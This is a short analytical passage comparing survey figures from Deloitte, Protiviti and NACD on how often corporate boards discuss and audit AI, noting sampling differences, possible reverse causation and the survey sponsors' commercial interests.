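Boards seem to be discussing AI more often. In Deloitte's early 2025 survey, 17% of respondents said their board discussed it at every meeting. A year later the figure was 26%, according to Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026). Different people answered the two surveys, so part of the rise may reflect who was surveyed. Protiviti also reports that companies whose boards regularly discuss AI get higher returns from it, but boards may discuss AI more when it is making money.

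Gartner, Deloitte, BCG, PwC and Protiviti all sell advice, and NACD offers training in AI oversight, so each has something to gain if directors feel unprepared. Answers about what boards have done are probably more reliable than opinions about how much they know. In NACD's 2025 survey of 211 people, reported by Sandlin and colleagues, more than 62% said their board had set aside time to discuss AI, but only 21% said it had audited where the company was using AI.
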